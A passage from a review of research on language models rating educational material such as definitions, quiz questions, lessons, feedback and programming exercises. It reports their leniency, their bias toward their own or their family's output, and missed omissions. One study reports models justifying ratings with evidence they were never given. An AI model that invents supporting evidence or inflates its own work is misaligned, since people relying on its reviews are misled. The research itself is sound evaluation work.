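The combined figures also obscure a weak result for explanations aimed at five-year-olds. The judge and the researcher agreed about warnings on 95% of these responses, but kappa was only 0.17. Very few of the explanations contained a warning, so chance could account for most of the agreement. The two disagreed on 8 of the 150 responses, and chance alone would have produced about 10 disagreements. Only this part of the sample included GPT-4o mini's own writing, 50 responses in all, so the study provides little evidence about self-validation.

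### Ratings of explanations

Explanations have no fixed list of senses to be compared with, and studies tend to rate them on general qualities instead. The highest correlation, a Spearman's rho of 0.707, comes from *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, a study of mathematics tutoring. It used replies to mistakes by pupils in the first five years of school, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. Eight tutors with an average of nearly three years' experience rated 40 replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, for caring and for how human they sounded, with six tutors rating each reply.

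GPT-4o judged the 40 replies, many of which it had written itself. Novice and expert tutors wrote the rest. The study is therefore partly a test of self-validation, but it reports a single correlation for all the replies, so GPT-4o may have been better or worse at judging its own replies than the tutors'.

Usefulness is more relevant than caring to teaching material, but its correlation was lower (0.541 against 0.787). Disagreement among the tutors doesn't explain the gap, because their average ratings were about equally reliable on both qualities, at roughly 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o seems to have recognised kind replies more easily than helpful ones, although with only 40 replies some of the difference may be chance.

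Even the usefulness scores don't measure missing content. The study defined a useful reply as one that leads pupils to find and correct the mistake themselves, rather than just giving them the answer, so a reply could score well because it left something out. That standard is sensible for tutoring, but a reviewer would count a missing step in a textbook's worked solution as a fault.

The same difficulty arises with programming. In *ExplainRoute*, by Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026), a model acting as a tutor responded to students' explanations of single lines of Java code. Four of the tutor's five versions asked the student a question, and the fifth explained the code directly. A different model, MiniMax-M2.7, rated the responses on five qualities, such as whether they diagnosed the student's understanding correctly and gave the student something to do next. Three teaching assistants from an introductory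 Java course rated 200 of the same responses, and their overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with MiniMax-M2.7's.

Much of that correlation may come from one obvious difference between the versions. In one version, the tutor couldn't see what the student had written, and both the judge and the assistants gave its 40 responses the lowest average score. If both had ranked those 40 below the other 160 but otherwise ordered the responses at random, the correlation would still have been 0.48. The judge may therefore have been good at recognising responses that ignored the student, but much worse at telling the others apart.

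Both the judge and the assistants found those 40 responses lacking, but the judge was far harsher, giving them an average of 2.82 out of 5 compared with the assistants' 3.92. The assistants' ratings weren't a very firm standard either, since their agreement with each other on the overall score was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.32). This was partly because they gave nearly everything top marks on three of the five qualities. Their kappa was 0.71 on whether a response gave the student something to do, where scores varied more.

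*Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) studied analogies such as comparing the atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electrons as planets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven graduate students scored 45 analogies, three for each of 15 concepts, on a scale of 1 to 3. They judged whether the comparison made intuitive sense, whether its parts corresponded properly, and whether it would help a learner. Claude was not among the 12 models that generated analogies for the study.

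| Quality | Claude and each student, mean Spearman's rho | Range across the seven students | Students with each other, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes intuitive sense | 0.368 | 0.130–0.581 | 0.382 |
| Parts correspond properly | 0.342 | 0.124–0.507 | 0.342 |
| Helps a learner | 0.511 | 0.269–0.678 | 0.381 |

Claude agreed least with the students, and the students agreed least with each other, on whether the parts corresponded properly. This is the most technical of the three questions and depends most on knowing the subject. The students also ranked the three analogies for each concept by how useful they were for learning. Barakat and Kochmar conclude that Claude is more reliable at ranking analogies than at giving them absolute scores, but their figures only partly support this. The correlations between Claude's ranking and those of the seven students average 0.50, which is higher than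 for the first two qualities but no better than for the third.

None of the three questions covers whether an analogy comes with a warning about its limits. Electrons don't travel in fixed orbits as planets do, and a student who isn't told this may take the comparison literally. An explanation that omits the warning could still get full marks from Claude and from every student.

Ranking these judges by their correlations would be a mistake because the correlations were calculated differently. The one for mathematics tutoring is between the average of six tutors' ratings and the average of ten GPT-4o ratings, while those for analogies are between Claude's ratings and one student's at a time. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores, which tends to raise the correlation. The correlations for analogies may be lower because of this difference in method, because the task is harder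 or because Claude is a weaker judge.

### Missing content and the limits of correlation

Model and human ratings can agree perfectly when both overlook the same gap, so separate scores for completeness are more informative than general ones. The most useful are the recall scores in the dictionary study, which support the conclusion that GPT-5.5, given a list of the senses, could tell which entries were missing more of them about as consistently as people could. The studies of tutoring and analogies had no completeness score, so their correlations are not evidence that the judge would notice a missing exception.

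The judge and the human raters can also make the same mistake when they score against the same faulty reference. Suppose the reference for "bat" lists the animal and the sports equipment but not the verb. They would all give a definition with the same gap 100 for recall. A definition that correctly includes the verb would lose marks for precision, because the rubric credits only meanings in the reference. The two sets of scores would agree, so their correlation would not reveal the mistake. In the dictionary study, people caught four faulty references because the researchers had asked them to report problems such as a missing common meaning. None of the judge's rubrics included a check that the reference was complete.

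Testing models on deliberately altered definitions avoids this dependence on what human raters notice. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) took definitions from an international standard, removed a phrase from some and swapped words in others. It then asked five models whether each definition was correct, without showing them the original. Four of the models rejected 87% to 94% of the definitions with a missing phrase, but also 62% to 84% of the correct ones. The published prompt didn't include the term being defined, which may explain some of these wrong rejections. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that accepted most of the correct definitions, and it missed 52% of the deletions but only 17% of the swapped words.

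## Model ratings against human ratings of questions, lessons and feedback

A quiz question can be factually accurate and still be bad, because the right answer is obvious or two of the options are defensible. Lessons and feedback are even harder to judge, since teachers often disagree about what makes them good. Models have rated all three, often generously, and they miss many problems besides omissions.

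### Generous scores for test questions

Kim, Khalil and Shin (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, gave the same 18 questions and the same guidelines to one human expert and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini). Each question tested critical thinking in seventh and eighth graders and had a reading passage and ten answer statements. The company MACAT produced the questions with a language model that the paper doesn't name, so it is unclear whether any of the four models was rating its own questions. The expert and the models rated each part of a question as 1 (unusable), 2 (needs changes) or 3 (ready, or nearly so).

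The models mostly gave 3s and rarely, if ever, gave a 1. On several parts, the expert gave a 1 to two of the 18 questions (about 11%). The expert's overall ratings also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.65, against 0.50 for GPT-4.5-preview and 0.39 for o3-mini. On the answer statements, o3-mini gave all 18 questions the same score, so an editor could not use those scores to tell which questions to fix.

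The expert's comments describe faults that the models tended to overlook. Some questions used vague or needlessly technical terms. Others gave the answer away, in one case by printing it word for word in the passage. A third group had a cultural bias, for example by presenting something only in a positive light and leaving out that people elsewhere might see it differently.

Only one expert rated the questions, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models were too lenient or the expert was too strict. A second expert might have passed both rejected questions. The comments are better evidence than the scores, since anyone can check whether an answer appears in the passage.

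The models were probably lenient partly because they had nothing to compare the questions with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models rating a single response without a reference tend to be generous, because most responses look strong in isolation. Leniency also varies widely between models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs that classified answers as right or wrong, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. Leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on a set of answers the judges disagreed about. Results from four older models from one company are therefore a poor basis for predicting how lenient another judge will be.

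### Faults of form and faults of content

*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of automatic question checking. One of the tools, SAQUET, combines fixed rules with a language model to test questions against 19 criteria for good question writing. It made 5,149 decisions and got 94.1% right. Human raters had found a flaw in only 356 of these cases, so a program that never reported a flaw would have scored 93.1%. SAQUET got all 19 decisions right for 38% of the questions.

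SAQUET was very good at detecting faults in a question's form. Its F1 for spotting "none of the above" as an option was between 0.91 and 1, depending on the subject. Its F1 was only between 0 and 0.46 for spotting questions with more than one correct answer, which requires knowing the subject.

GPT-4 had a similar weakness in a study of dental questions by Wu and colleagues (2026), which Moore and Diana summarise. Two experts had identified 44 flaws in 43 questions. GPT-4 found all 7 duplicates, but only 3 of 8 flawed sets of wrong options, 1 of 6 incorrect or missing answers, and 1 of 23 off-topic questions. Off-topic questions are harder to recognise than duplicates because the reviewer has to know what the course is supposed to cover. Every question in the test was flawed, so the study can't show how many sound ones GPT-4 would have flagged.

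Newer models don't necessarily solve this. In *BenchMarker* (2026), language models judge questions by a similar set of 19 rules. According to Moore and Diana, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.66 on questions used to test AI systems, but only 0.39 on educational ones.

Models can also answer the question instead of rating it. Gérard and colleagues (2026), also in the review, flagged a pharmacology question when two models chose the same answer and it contradicted the answer key. The reported percentages imply that this method caught 6 of 17 faulty questions and wrongly flagged 5 of 70 sound ones. The false-alarm rate is tolerable, but the method missed about two thirds of the faulty questions.

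### A small model that checks its own questions

*Generate-Then-Validate* (Wei, Stamper and Carvalho, 2026) tested self-validation in the strict sense. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 41 learning objectives in environmental science, 8,200 in all. Simple rules removed malformed questions, leaving 6,043.

Phi-2 then answered each of its own questions, with the options shuffled and "none of the above" added. A question survived only if Phi-2 gave one of the original options a probability above 90%, and 3,426 did. In the last step, Phi-2 compared how probable the question's wording was with and without each learning objective in the prompt:

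relevance of objective L to question Q = log Pr(Q | L) − log Pr(Q)

If the most relevant objective was the one Phi-2 had written the question for, the question stayed. This removed only another 221, about 6%.

Seven science teachers answered 64 of the surviving questions and said whether each one tested a stated objective. For half the questions, the researchers had swapped in the wrong objective. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same two tasks.

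In the check on answers, Phi-2 agreed with the majority of the teachers on 58 of the 64 answers. Its kappa of 0.87 was higher than the average of 0.70 between pairs of teachers. Raising the required probability also made Phi-2 and Gemini agree more often. However, a question passes this check most easily when its answer is obvious, so the check would not catch the giveaways that Kim's expert objected to.

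On the check of objectives, Phi-2's average kappa with individual teachers was 0.62, slightly higher than the teachers' 0.58 with each other. But half of the judgements concerned swapped objectives, and the teacher majority rejected all 32 of those. The majority also rejected 11 of the 32 questions with their original objective, about a third, although Phi-2 had approved all of them.

Gemini did better as an outside judge. The published counts imply that it rejected 7 of those 11 questions and 3 of the 21 that the teachers accepted. The sample is small, but the results support using a second, stronger model rather than having a small one check its own questions.

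Wei and colleagues don't report why the teachers rejected the 11 questions. One possibility is that Phi-2 only compared objectives with one another, and a question can fit its own objective better than the other 40 without testing it well. The eight objectives in the study asked students to "explain", "describe" or "define" something, but a student can pick an option from a list without doing any of these.

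### A separate validator for programming questions

In *CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes questions about Python code from a course's materials. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, judges seven aspects of each question, with tools for running code and doing arithmetic. Six experienced programming teachers reviewed 288 questions and said whether they agreed with each of GPT-5-mini's verdicts.

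The paper's "success rates" of 80% to 99% are the shares of questions that both GPT-5-mini and the teacher accepted, so they depend mainly on how well GPT-4.1 writes questions. Measuring what the validator added requires looking at the questions that the teachers considered faulty. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, which give only a range for the last two rows.

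| Aspect | Accepted by both | Faulty, according to the teacher | Faults GPT-5-mini caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the learning objective | 98.6% | 1 | 0 |
| Question is clear | 97.9% | 6 | 0 |
| Code is valid and suits the concept | 95.5% | 9 | 0 |
| Marked answer is correct | 92.0% | 12 | 8 |
| Explanation of the right answer | 92.4% | 15 | 9 |
| Explanation of the wrong options | 86.1% | 27–40 | at most 13 |
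| Quality of the wrong options | 79.9% | 45–58 | at most 13 |

Duan and colleagues list clarity and code validity among the aspects on which the system is highly reliable. That description fits GPT-4.1, which made few mistakes in those aspects, but GPT-5-mini caught none of them. A validator that approved every question would have scored the same 97.9% for clarity. GPT-5-mini was most useful on the marked answers, which it could check by running the code and comparing the result.

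GPT-5-mini did worst on the wrong options, which should reflect mistakes students really make, such as confusing an item's position in a list with its value. The teachers found many of these options too obviously wrong. It also approved explanations that were correct but incomplete. One didn't explain how a loop behaved after it printed "stop", which a student would need to know to follow the program.

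The true detection rates may be even lower. Duan and colleagues showed the teachers GPT-5-mini's verdict before asking for theirs, and each question had only one reviewer. A teacher who saw an approval may have looked less carefully for faults.

### Near-perfect scores for lessons

Leniency is more of a problem when rating whole lessons, because the criteria are broad and most competent lessons meet them to some degree. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used three systems built on Gemini models to write mathematics and science activities. The simplest made a single request to the model. The second divided the work among several specialised copies of the model, and the third had several copies discuss and revise one another's drafts.

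A model judge, which the paper doesn't name, scored 120 activities on four criteria worth 11 points in total. Every activity got full marks for fitting its objectives and for encouraging active learning. The average total ranged only from 9.9 to 10.6 across the 12 combinations of system and Gemini model. On a second rubric, every average was at least 65.5, apparently out of 68.

Twenty teachers reviewed 30 of the activities, and their scores don't show that they were far more discerning. They gave the three systems average scores of 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05 out of 11, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The teachers' agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was no better than chance, although kappa tends to be low when nearly everyone gives high marks.

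The differences appeared in the teachers' written comments. The teachers clearly preferred the system with discussion and complained about omissions in the other systems' work. Some activities had no printable worksheet, and one plan didn't adapt the task for students at different levels, although this had been requested.

Comparing lessons directly can reveal differences between those with similar scores. For *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 51 expert tutors compared pairs of AI-written study plans for the same student, and their 2,028 reviews clearly distinguished most of the models. But a tutor choosing between two plans may not notice something both lack.

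High scores can also make a lenient judge look accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rate 12 published science units from 0 to 3 on nine criteria. Two experts said whether they agreed with the ratings.

| Model judge | Average score (out of 3) | Experts agreed with the score | Experts agreed with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
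| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |

Gemini's average means it gave the top score at least 95% of the time. The researchers had chosen units of recognised high quality, so a judge that gave everything a 3 would probably have done about as well as Gemini. We can't tell from the study how Gemini would have scored a poor unit. The experts disagreed with most of Claude's scores but accepted most of its reasoning, so they may have seen its criticisms as valid but too minor to deduct a point for.

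### Contradictions in programming exercises

Models do much better when the fault is a contradiction and the input includes both of the conflicting parts. A programming exercise usually has a task description, a code template for students to fill in, a model solution and a set of automatic tests. If the description asks for a function called `calculateTotal` and the template contains one called `getPrice`, students don't know whether to rename it or write a new one.

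The clearest educational example of a meaning-consistency check is *LLM-Based Multi-Artifact Consistency Verification for Programming Exercise Quality Assurance* (Dietrich, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted 93 contradictions in 91 altered versions of three Java exercises from a German university. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed the changes, and the researchers edited or discarded them. Four other models then each checked every version for contradictions three times.

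| Model judge | Contradictions found | Reports that were correct | False reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91% | 63% | 0.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 84% | 51% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 91% | 43% | 1.2 |

Even small, cheap models found most of the contradictions. A run with o4-mini took about 33 seconds and cost 3 cents. The model found 96% of the cases where two documents disagreed about the type of value a function returns, and 83% of those where they used different names for the same thing. It did better on the simplest exercise than on the longest, which had a story and several connected classes.

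The main drawback is the time people spend on false reports. Seven out of ten reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem in an educational system already in use, where the model judge's main failure was the number of false alarms it raised. Dietrich and colleagues tested no unaltered exercises, so their study doesn't give a false-alarm rate for sound material. Contradictions that instructors introduce by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

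The check covered only mismatches in names and in a few features of the code. The researchers also defined a category for gaps in scope and coverage but left it for future work. Finding those gaps would need a different method. For example, if students must write a function that averages a list of numbers, the description, template, solution and tests may all omit the case of an empty list. Because they agree, a search for contradictions finds nothing, and a student's program may crash when the list is empty.

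### Feedback that covers a great deal

Models prefer fuller text, sometimes more than learners do. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by 321 Japanese high-school students with ratings by six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The students and models used the same three-point scale to rate AI-written feedback on the students' answers to biology questions. The feedback came in six types, including one that emphasised keywords, one that gave praise, and a "Coverage" type that presented all the information needed to reach the right answer.

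A model's rating differed from the students' average by at least one point in 387 cases, and it was higher in 372 of them. Coverage feedback made up a sixth of the messages but accounted for 153 of those 372 cases. The models overrated it even for ease of understanding. They also tended to overrate feedback with arrows and symbols, and sometimes justified a rating with evidence they didn't have, such as agreement with a teacher's explanation they had not been given.

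The study shows that models associate a large amount of information with high quality on almost any criterion. It doesn't prove that they were wrong about quality, because students may dislike long feedback that would help them, and they are poorly placed to judge whether it is complete. The models' task was also to predict how learners would respond, and no one checked the feedback for missing content.

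That preference doesn't help them find a particular gap. For example, a student might think that 1 is a prime number. One piece of feedback explains factors, lists the primes up to 50, shows how to test a large number and points out that 2 is the only even prime, but never mentions that a prime must be greater than 1. Another says only "A prime number must be greater than 1." A judge that scores coverage by how much the text contains will rate the first higher, even though the student could read it and still believe that 1 is prime. To notice the problem, the judge would have to check whether the text includes what this student needs to know.

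## Experiments that test a model against its own output

In most of the rating studies, one model wrote the content and another judged it. Phi-2, however, filtered its own quiz questions, and it approved 11 that most of the teachers rejected. Any weak judge might have made those mistakes. To isolate the effects of self-validation, researchers compare a model's output with its own later answers, or compare how it judges its own text with how it judges text from other sources.

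### Questions drawn from the model's own explanation

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, tested whether a model can answer questions about an explanation it wrote once it can no longer see the explanation. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a concept, such as graph theory, and writes a detailed explanation of it.
2. The same model turns the explanation into multiple-choice questions and lists the correct options. Its prompt tells it to use only what the explanation contains.
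3. It rewords each question three times.
4. It answers every version without seeing the explanation or its own answer key.

The accuracy score is the share of answers that match the key. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro tested GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B on 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a standard test of academic knowledge. Each model received 20 questions per concept, including the reworded ones, for a total of about 5,600.

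The accuracies, which the paper plots but doesn't list, run from roughly 30% to 70%, compared with roughly 50% to 90% on MMLU-Pro itself. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that models explain concepts better than they understand them, but the two tests aren't equally hard. MMLU-Pro questions have one right answer, while the paper's sample question on graph theory has ten options, five of them correct. If a model must select exactly those five, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

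A low score is also ambiguous, because it shows that two of the model's outputs conflict but not whether the error is in the explanation, the question, the answer key or the final answer. For example, if an explanation wrongly states that 1 is prime and the answer key repeats the error, the model loses the mark if it later answers correctly.

The scores correlated with MMLU-Pro results at 0.361, so they account for about 13% of the variation in those results. The first version of the paper called this correlation strong, and a later version called it moderate. The reported p-value is consistent with 65 data points, which would be five models in 13 subjects, so the correlation may partly reflect subjects that are hard for every model. The correlation is weak support for the paper's suggestion that the test could rank models without an outside set of questions.

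The models were much more consistent across different wordings of the same question. A stability score of 1 means that a model gave the same answer to all four versions of a question, and the averages ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models can therefore give stable answers that often contradict their own answer key, and rewording the question would not expose the conflict.

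A more basic limit of the test is that a model can get a perfect score despite any omission its questions don't touch. If a model's definition of a prime leaves out "greater than 1", the model can still write questions about 7, 9 and 15 and answer them all correctly. A question about 1 would probably reveal the problem, but nothing in the explanation suggests asking one.

### Recognising an incomplete argument

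Mancoridis and Hitzig measured conceptual self-consistency, or how often a model applies a concept the same way when writing something and when later evaluating it. They ran 12 paired tests on ten models (including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro), covering 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. In some tests, the model altered a multiple-choice question to make a different option correct, then answered the altered question. In others, it wrote an example, a list of properties or a piece of reasoning to meet given requirements, then judged whether the result met them.

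The table shows average results across the models for seven of the tests. Guessing would give 50% on each.

| What the model had to write | How often it later agreed that it had done so |
|---|---|
| A valid example of the concept | 94% |
| An invalid example | 83% |
| Properties the concept reliably has | 89% |
| A right answer with sound reasoning | 83% |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 79% |
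| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% |

The last row is the most relevant to omissions. The models usually recognised reasoning they had deliberately made wrong, but did no better than chance with reasoning they had deliberately left incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its own incomplete reasoning only 23% of the time.

Some of those failures may come from the writing step. In the paper's example, the question asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the answer is 11 because it "is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3". Mancoridis and Hitzig call this reasoning incomplete because it doesn't rule out divisibility by 5. But it does eliminate the other three options, so judging it sufficient would be reasonable. Mancoridis and Hitzig audited a sample of outputs mainly for format, which doesn't establish that the intended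 gaps were real.

Another weakness of the scoring is that "yes" is always the consistent answer in ten of the 12 tests, so a model that said yes to everything would get full marks on those ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a general tendency to agree.

A follow-up experiment tested whether consistent models are safer, using 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. Some were omissions, such as failing to tell a heart patient with chest tightness to get urgent help. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. After adjusting for medical exam performance, perfect consistency was associated with roughly three times the odds of repeating a mistake, compared with chance-level consistency.

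This "consistency dilemma" is a correlation across no more than ten models, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). Without the incomplete-reasoning test, the estimated effect falls by 45% and is no longer statistically significant under the stricter of the paper's two main calculations (p = 0.24). This dependence on one test is puzzling, because a model that recognises its own incomplete reasoning should leave out less. A general tendency to answer yes might explain it. Still, the results give no reason to treat a consistent model as an accurate one.

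### Writing a weak answer and then marking it

An adaptive test gives each student harder or easier tasks depending on earlier results. When a model invents the tasks as it goes, no real student has tried them before, so developers may use the model to simulate students too. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, proposed a check on such simulations. A model writes an answer at a chosen skill level x, between 0 and 1, and then scores it. The two steps agree if:

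average score of answers written at level x ≈ x

The researchers created 150 fictional students and assigned each one a level in each of 24 Python programming skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each student's code for six assignments, with deliberate errors and omissions where the student was weak. It then scored the code with a rubric, without being told the intended levels. This produced 7,788 pairs of intended and observed scores.

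The correlation was 0.698, so the scores accounted for about half of the intended variation. They were 0.059 too high on average. When Lee and colleagues converted the scores to eight proficiency levels, only 34.8% matched exactly and 64.4% were within one level. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much worse and scored its own code 0.31 too high.

Agreement was strongest for features that are easy to spot in the code, such as checking a value before storing it (a correlation of 0.88). The correlation was about zero for design skills, such as making different classes respond to the same command in their own ways.

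When the fictional student was supposed to lack a skill entirely, Sonnet 4.6 scored the skill as absent in 60% of cases and as "mastered" in 9%. No other level had a higher rate of exact matches, perhaps because the rubric names each skill the scorer should look for. In some of the other 40%, Sonnet 4.6 may have included the skill despite its instructions, rather than missing its absence when scoring. Only an independent reading of the code could show whether the writing or the scoring went wrong. For the same reason, the high scores don't prove that the model was lenient towards its own work, though Lee and colleagues partly interpret them that way.

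Lee and colleagues describe agreement between a simulated answer's intended level and the model's score for it as necessary but not sufficient for a valid assessment. It is necessary when the assessment relies on simulated students, because a mismatch means that the model failed either to write at the intended level or to score correctly. It isn't sufficient because the model may make the same error in both tasks. Suppose it is asked for a 0.5 answer, writes one that an experienced teacher would score 0.7, and then scores it 0.5. The agreement is perfect, but the model will underrate real students. Lee and colleagues consider such matching errors unlikely because the writing and scoring prompts differ. That seems optimistic, since the responses to both prompts depend on how the same model represents a middling student's ability.

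### Do model judges favour their own writing?

Researchers call it self-preference when a model judge rates its own text more highly than the text deserves. A high score alone doesn't show self-preference, because the text may deserve it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this can mislead. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to judge the answers, and may choose its own bad answer more or less by guessing. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competing one and measured how strongly the judge favoured its own. They then repeated the measurement with the judge's answer replaced by an equally unsuccessful one from a different model, and counted only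 the difference between the two results as self-preference.

These are some of the larger and smaller differences:

| Judge | Task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Academic knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
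| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. This is the strongest evidence against treating self-preference as the main problem with model judges. However, the average includes judges that favoured other models' bad answers over their own, and it hides sizeable effects in a few others. Some of those effects are based on few cases, such as 20 for Qwen 2.5 72B in mathematics. Most of the judges are also old models by now.

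This finding offers only limited reassurance about self-validation, because the judges still often chose the worse answer, whoever had written it. A study of mathematics marking listed by OpenTrain found that models assessed reasoning more accurately on problems they had solved correctly themselves. A model that gets a topic wrong is therefore likely to judge content on that topic poorly, even if it does not favour its own writing.

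### Does a second model family help?

Using another model from the same company as the judge may not remove a model's bias toward its own output. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) on answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own writing, but a larger or smaller model from its family had written some of the answers. Each family's answers received more support from that family's judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and an average of 6.7. Qwen answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others.

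Familiarity may be part of the reason. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's answers as in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

Other studies give less uniform results:

- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
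- *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the opposite in Llama 3 8B, and no family preference in Llama or Mistral models.
- *UDA* (2025) reports that some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.
- On a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Bias was comparatively low on criteria that were easier to verify.

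*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were also modestly more lenient when judging responses from their own family. However, GPT-5.5 scored Claude's dictionary definitions above its own. A publisher can't know whether a particular model will favour its own output, or by how much, without testing it on the material in question.

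A judge from another family avoids the extra support that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it has other faults. In their experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, a serious problem for every family's writing. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges misleading cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one option. A second judge from the same family recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy, and the best choice of outside family depended on the cue. A judge from another family may also share the general preference for machine-written text that GPT-4o seemed to show with Polish definitions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic essay scorers tended to rate GPT-written text above human writing.

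Lee and colleagues recommend scoring with a model from a different family but didn't test this. None of these experiments measured whether a model from a second family finds more missing content in an explanation.

### Agreement with a shared gap

A model can answer its own questions about the incomplete definition of a prime, call the definition valid and give it full marks. Each of these tests checks one of the model's outputs against another, so it does not reveal a mistake that affects both. Sampling many answers and filtering them with the same model has the same limitation.

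This can happen even if the model would say that 1 isn't prime when asked directly, because the writing and checking prompts may not lead it to use that fact.

A second model may not solve this, because models also tend to agree with one another. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' academic English, models' scores agreed with each other more closely than with human scores in virtually all comparisons. Shared errors could explain this pattern, but so could models scoring more consistently than humans.

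Disagreement between a model's outputs is more informative than agreement. If a model's definition of a prime number implies that 1 is prime, but the model says 1 isn't prime when asked directly, at least one of the two statements is wrong, and a reviewer knows to check both.

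## Experiments with planted errors: what model reviewers catch and miss

Planted errors can reveal a gap that everyone overlooks, which ratings and self-consistency tests can't do. Researchers delete something from some copies of a complete text, add wrong material to others, and compare how often a reviewer notices each kind of error. When Dietrich and colleagues planted contradictions in programming exercises, even small models found most of them. Models are much worse at finding planted omissions.

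The experiments below use answer keys, clinical notes, summaries and poems, starting with the material closest to teaching. None of them tests how well a model checks its own writing, because most of the text came from people, reference works or simple programs.

### Answer keys with missing answers

A teacher who asks "Which words can mean 'throw away'?" needs a list of acceptable answers. If the list leaves out a good answer, a student who gives it loses a mark. Chen and colleagues asked models to review 240 lists of this kind. They took them from WordNet, the database of English word senses, and each contained three to eight words that share a meaning. The reviewer saw a description of the meaning, an example sentence and one of three versions of the key:

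- a sound key, with every word that WordNet lists
- a key with two wrong words added, such as an opposite or a broader term
- a key with two correct words removed

The reviewers were three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from an open model family released in 2024. Each model had to identify which words to remove and which to add. It got credit for a missing word only if it identified that exact word, which is harder than flagging that something is missing.

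| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Removals proposed per sound key | Additions proposed per sound key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models rarely proposed the right word when one was missing, even though they proposed, on average, more than one addition to keys that needed none.

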